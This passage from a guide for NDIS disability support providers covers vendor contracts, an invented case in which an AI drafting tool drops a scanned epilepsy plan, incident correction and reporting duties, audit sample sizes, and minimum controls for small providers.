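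After a faulty decision, a provider puts things right first for the person affected, then for everyone else the same fault could have affected. Providers, like Idaho's health department, can easily correct one file without fixing the cause.

### What a vendor contract must secure

A provider can carry out several of these steps only if the supplier cooperates. The contract should cover five matters.

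| Term | What the supplier should agree to | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data limits | Use participants' information only for this service, state where it holds the data, and not train models on it | Private records help to build another product |
| Notice of model changes | Give notice before changing the model or its settings, with time for new tests | A tool that passed in March behaves differently in June |
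| Access to logs | Supply the inputs, draft, model version and time for every output | Nobody can tell which plans a fault affected |
| Error reporting | Pass on faults that other customers find, and investigate those the provider reports | Each provider discovers the same fault through its own participants |
| Exit | Export plans and logs in a usable format, then delete its copies | The provider keeps a bad tool because it can't retrieve its records |

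Time limits make these promises enforceable. For example, the contract could require the supplier to warn the provider within 24 hours of learning about a fault that might endanger someone. After an incident, the provider should copy the relevant logs into its own record, which the incident rules require it to keep for seven years.

A small provider can rarely negotiate with a large software company, but it can read the standard terms and refuse to use the product for support plans if those terms provide for neither logs nor notice of changes.

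The provider still owes its duties to participants, however good its contract with the supplier is. The participant receives her support from the provider, which has agreed to check on her at 3 a.m. while she sleeps. The supplier can't do that, and she may never have heard of it. The Code and the incident rules bind the provider, so the NDIS Commission can take action over its registration even if the supplier has promised to cover every loss. Consumer law may also require the provider to deliver its services with due care and skill. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre notes that some laws limit each wrongdoer's liability to its share of the damage, but this concerns who pays afterwards.

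### A support plan without seizure monitoring

In an invented case, Elena has epilepsy and lives in a shared house run by a registered provider with 46 participants. A nurse wrote her epilepsy plan, which requires night staff to check on her every hour and respond to her bed alarm. The provider keeps the plan as a scanned document.

The provider buys a tool that drafts yearly support plans from daily notes and attachments. The tool can't read scans and skips them without a warning. Elena has had no recorded seizures at night for months, so the draft describes her as sleeping well and needing no overnight support.

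Before using the tool, the provider tested it on 30 typed records, so the test did not reveal the problem with scans. The person signing a plan was also supposed to compare the draft with a one-page list of the participant's life-critical instructions. Carol, the team leader, was covering two houses that week and compared the draft with the daily notes instead. They agreed because the tool had used the same notes. The provider had also planned to go through the draft with Elena, but the software made the plan active as soon as Carol approved it.

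The proper comparison would have taken a few minutes. Carol would have seen that the hourly checks and the alarm were missing, rung the nurse, restored both and recorded a near miss.

**Correction.** Agency workers follow the new plan on Wednesday and Thursday nights. On Friday at 9 p.m. Sam, a regular night worker, notices that the hourly checks are missing from the plan and calls Deb, the on-call manager. Deb tells him to restart the checks and turn on the alarm immediately, without waiting to find out why the checks disappeared. She asks Elena how she has been feeling and gets medical advice about whether Elena could have had a seizure that nobody saw. Deb then suspends AI drafting in every house.

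**Checking other plans.** According to the provider's logs, the tool has drafted plans for 31 participants, nine of whom have scanned attachments. Staff check those nine the same night and find that one man's plan no longer includes the instruction to turn him at 2 a.m. to prevent pressure sores. Over the weekend, a nurse and another team leader check all 31 plans against the original documents and find a missing food allergy in a plan that hasn't started yet. Searching only for the word "seizure" would have missed both omissions.

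The provider also has to find copies of Elena's plan. It sent one to her support coordinator and attached another to a report for her next support needs assessment. Unless it corrects the report, she could lose her funding for help at night.

**Disclosure.** On Saturday Deb tells Elena what happened, using words and pictures that Elena uses. Elena's sister is there because Elena wants her to be. Deb explains which two nights staff missed, what could have happened and what has changed. Saying only that the computer made a mistake would be misleading, because the provider hadn't tested scans and Carol approved the plan without the required check.

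The incident rules require the provider to have procedures for involving Elena in resolving the incident and for giving her information about independent advocates. To take part, she needs to be told about the incident. She might say that the hourly checks wake her and that she would prefer to rely on the alarm. The provider should take this to the nurse, because Elena is entitled to raise the question and it should not have been settled accidentally by software.

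The rules also entitle Carol to procedural fairness. An investigator should ask why she was covering two houses and why the software let her activate a plan without completing the comparison. Nobody should change the original draft, even to correct it. The 2026 amendments created offences for giving false or misleading information and for intentionally destroying records to defraud the NDIS, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The amendments also strengthened protection for whistleblowers, which could matter to a worker like Sam if a manager asked him to keep quiet.

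### Whether the provider must report it

The provider has to record Elena's case in its own incident system, which must cover any omission that harmed or could have harmed a participant. It may also have to notify the NDIS Commission, depending on what happened. The table applies the incident rules and *Reportable incidents* (2019), the NDIS Commission's detailed guidance for registered providers.

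| What happened | Must the provider notify the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Carol corrects the draft before anyone uses it | Probably not, but it should record a near miss |
| Staff miss two nights of monitoring and Elena seems unharmed | Probably, as possible neglect |
| Elena has a seizure, falls and breaks her wrist | Yes, as a serious injury |
| A hospital observes Elena after a seizure but finds no injury | Probably, as possible neglect |
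| Elena dies during an unmonitored seizure | Yes |

The second row is the hardest to judge. The Commission's description of neglect includes a single significant failure to fulfil a duty that has the potential for significant harm, and two nights without seizure monitoring fit that description. But several of the Commission's examples involve intentional or reckless conduct, so the provider could argue that an honest mistake falls outside the definition. Notifying would be safer, because the rules cover alleged incidents as well as proven ones, and a provider must report even if it believes it acted properly.

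The incident must also have happened "in connection with" the provider's support, a phrase the Commission interprets broadly. Its guidance gives the example of a speech pathologist whose eating plan doesn't properly address choking risks. If the person later chokes at home while following the plan, the injury may be connected to the pathologist's service. An AI-drafted plan that leaves out seizure monitoring is very similar, and it makes no difference that software wrote the first version.

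Deb should count the 24-hour limit from Sam's call, which gives the provider until 9 p.m. on Saturday, because weekends don't extend it. She can notify the Commission by phone or in writing, with a description of the incident, its effect on Elena and the immediate response. The provider then has until the following Friday, five business days after the call, to send witnesses' details and its further plans in writing. If the man who missed his 2 a.m. turns has developed a serious pressure sore, that may be another reportable incident that needs its own notice.

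The Commission can require a final report within 60 business days of the written follow-up, or order an independent investigation at the provider's expense. An unregistered provider doesn't have these reporting duties, but it must still follow the Code, and Elena can complain to the Commission.

### How many plans to audit

Suppose the provider had audited a random sample of plans instead of waiting for Sam to notice. If a share p of all plans contain an error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen plans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a simple rule:

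(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor checks 60 plans and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 5%. One error would raise the limit to about 8%. If the auditor checks 300 plans and finds no errors, the limit is about 1%.

A clean sample therefore doesn't show that the tool makes no errors. A provider with 2,000 plans could audit 300, find nothing wrong and still have up to about 20 faulty plans. The rule also assumes that the sample is random and that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit doubles, so 60 clean plans would support an upper limit of 10% on the error rate rather than 5%.

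Random sampling works well for finding common mistakes but badly for rare, severe ones. If the tool drops a life-critical instruction from one plan in 500, an audit of 300 plans has about a 55% chance of finding no such omission. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the provider would need to audit about 30,000 plans and find no omissions. That is far more plans than most providers will ever write.

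To catch dangerous omissions, staff should instead check the life-critical instructions in every plan. They can also test the tool with difficult files, such as a scanned epilepsy plan or a handwritten allergy warning, and investigate each near miss as if it had caused harm. Random audits can cover lower-risk details, such as someone's preferred breakfast. A provider with only 46 participants doesn't need a sample, because someone can read every plan.

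### What a small provider can simplify

These controls cost money that many providers don't have. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Confidence in using AI responsibly had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* describes the cost of customised tools as prohibitive for many social care providers.

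The incident rules let a provider adapt its incident system to its size, but even a small registered provider must meet the minimum requirements. The centre's short guidance is meant for early or low-risk uses of AI. A sole trader who asks a chatbot to draft a seizure plan is using AI for a high-risk task, however small the business.

A provider that uses AI for support plans can't safely do without a few controls:

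- a list of the tools its workers use, including free ones
- a ban on putting identifiable information into public chatbots
- a named person who signs each plan and has the power to change it
- a check of every life-critical instruction against the original documents
- saved copies of the draft and the signed version
- a way to stop the tool and keep working from the last approved plan
- a procedure for recording incidents, telling the people affected and, if registered, notifying the Commission

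The rest can be simpler. A spreadsheet is enough for the list of tools, and two risk levels may work as well as five. In a business with six workers, one person can be responsible for every tool, though someone else should check the plans she writes. A sole trader could arrange for another practitioner to check their plans, with the participant's consent.

Small providers can also share some of the work. Several could pay one specialist to test a tool on invented records, including scans and contradictory notes. A peak body could negotiate standard contract terms and publish the faults its members find. Each provider would still have to test the tool on its own kinds of records and check its own plans, because a shared test can't show whether Elena's epilepsy plan was in her file.

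The essential check doesn't take long. A provider that writes 40 plans a year and spends 15 minutes checking the life-critical instructions in each would spend 10 hours a year on checks. A tool that saves half an hour per plan would still save 10 hours overall. If the provider can't spare those 15 minutes, or has nobody qualified to judge a seizure instruction, it should copy the nurse's wording into the plan by hand and use AI only for low-risk work such as the newsletter.
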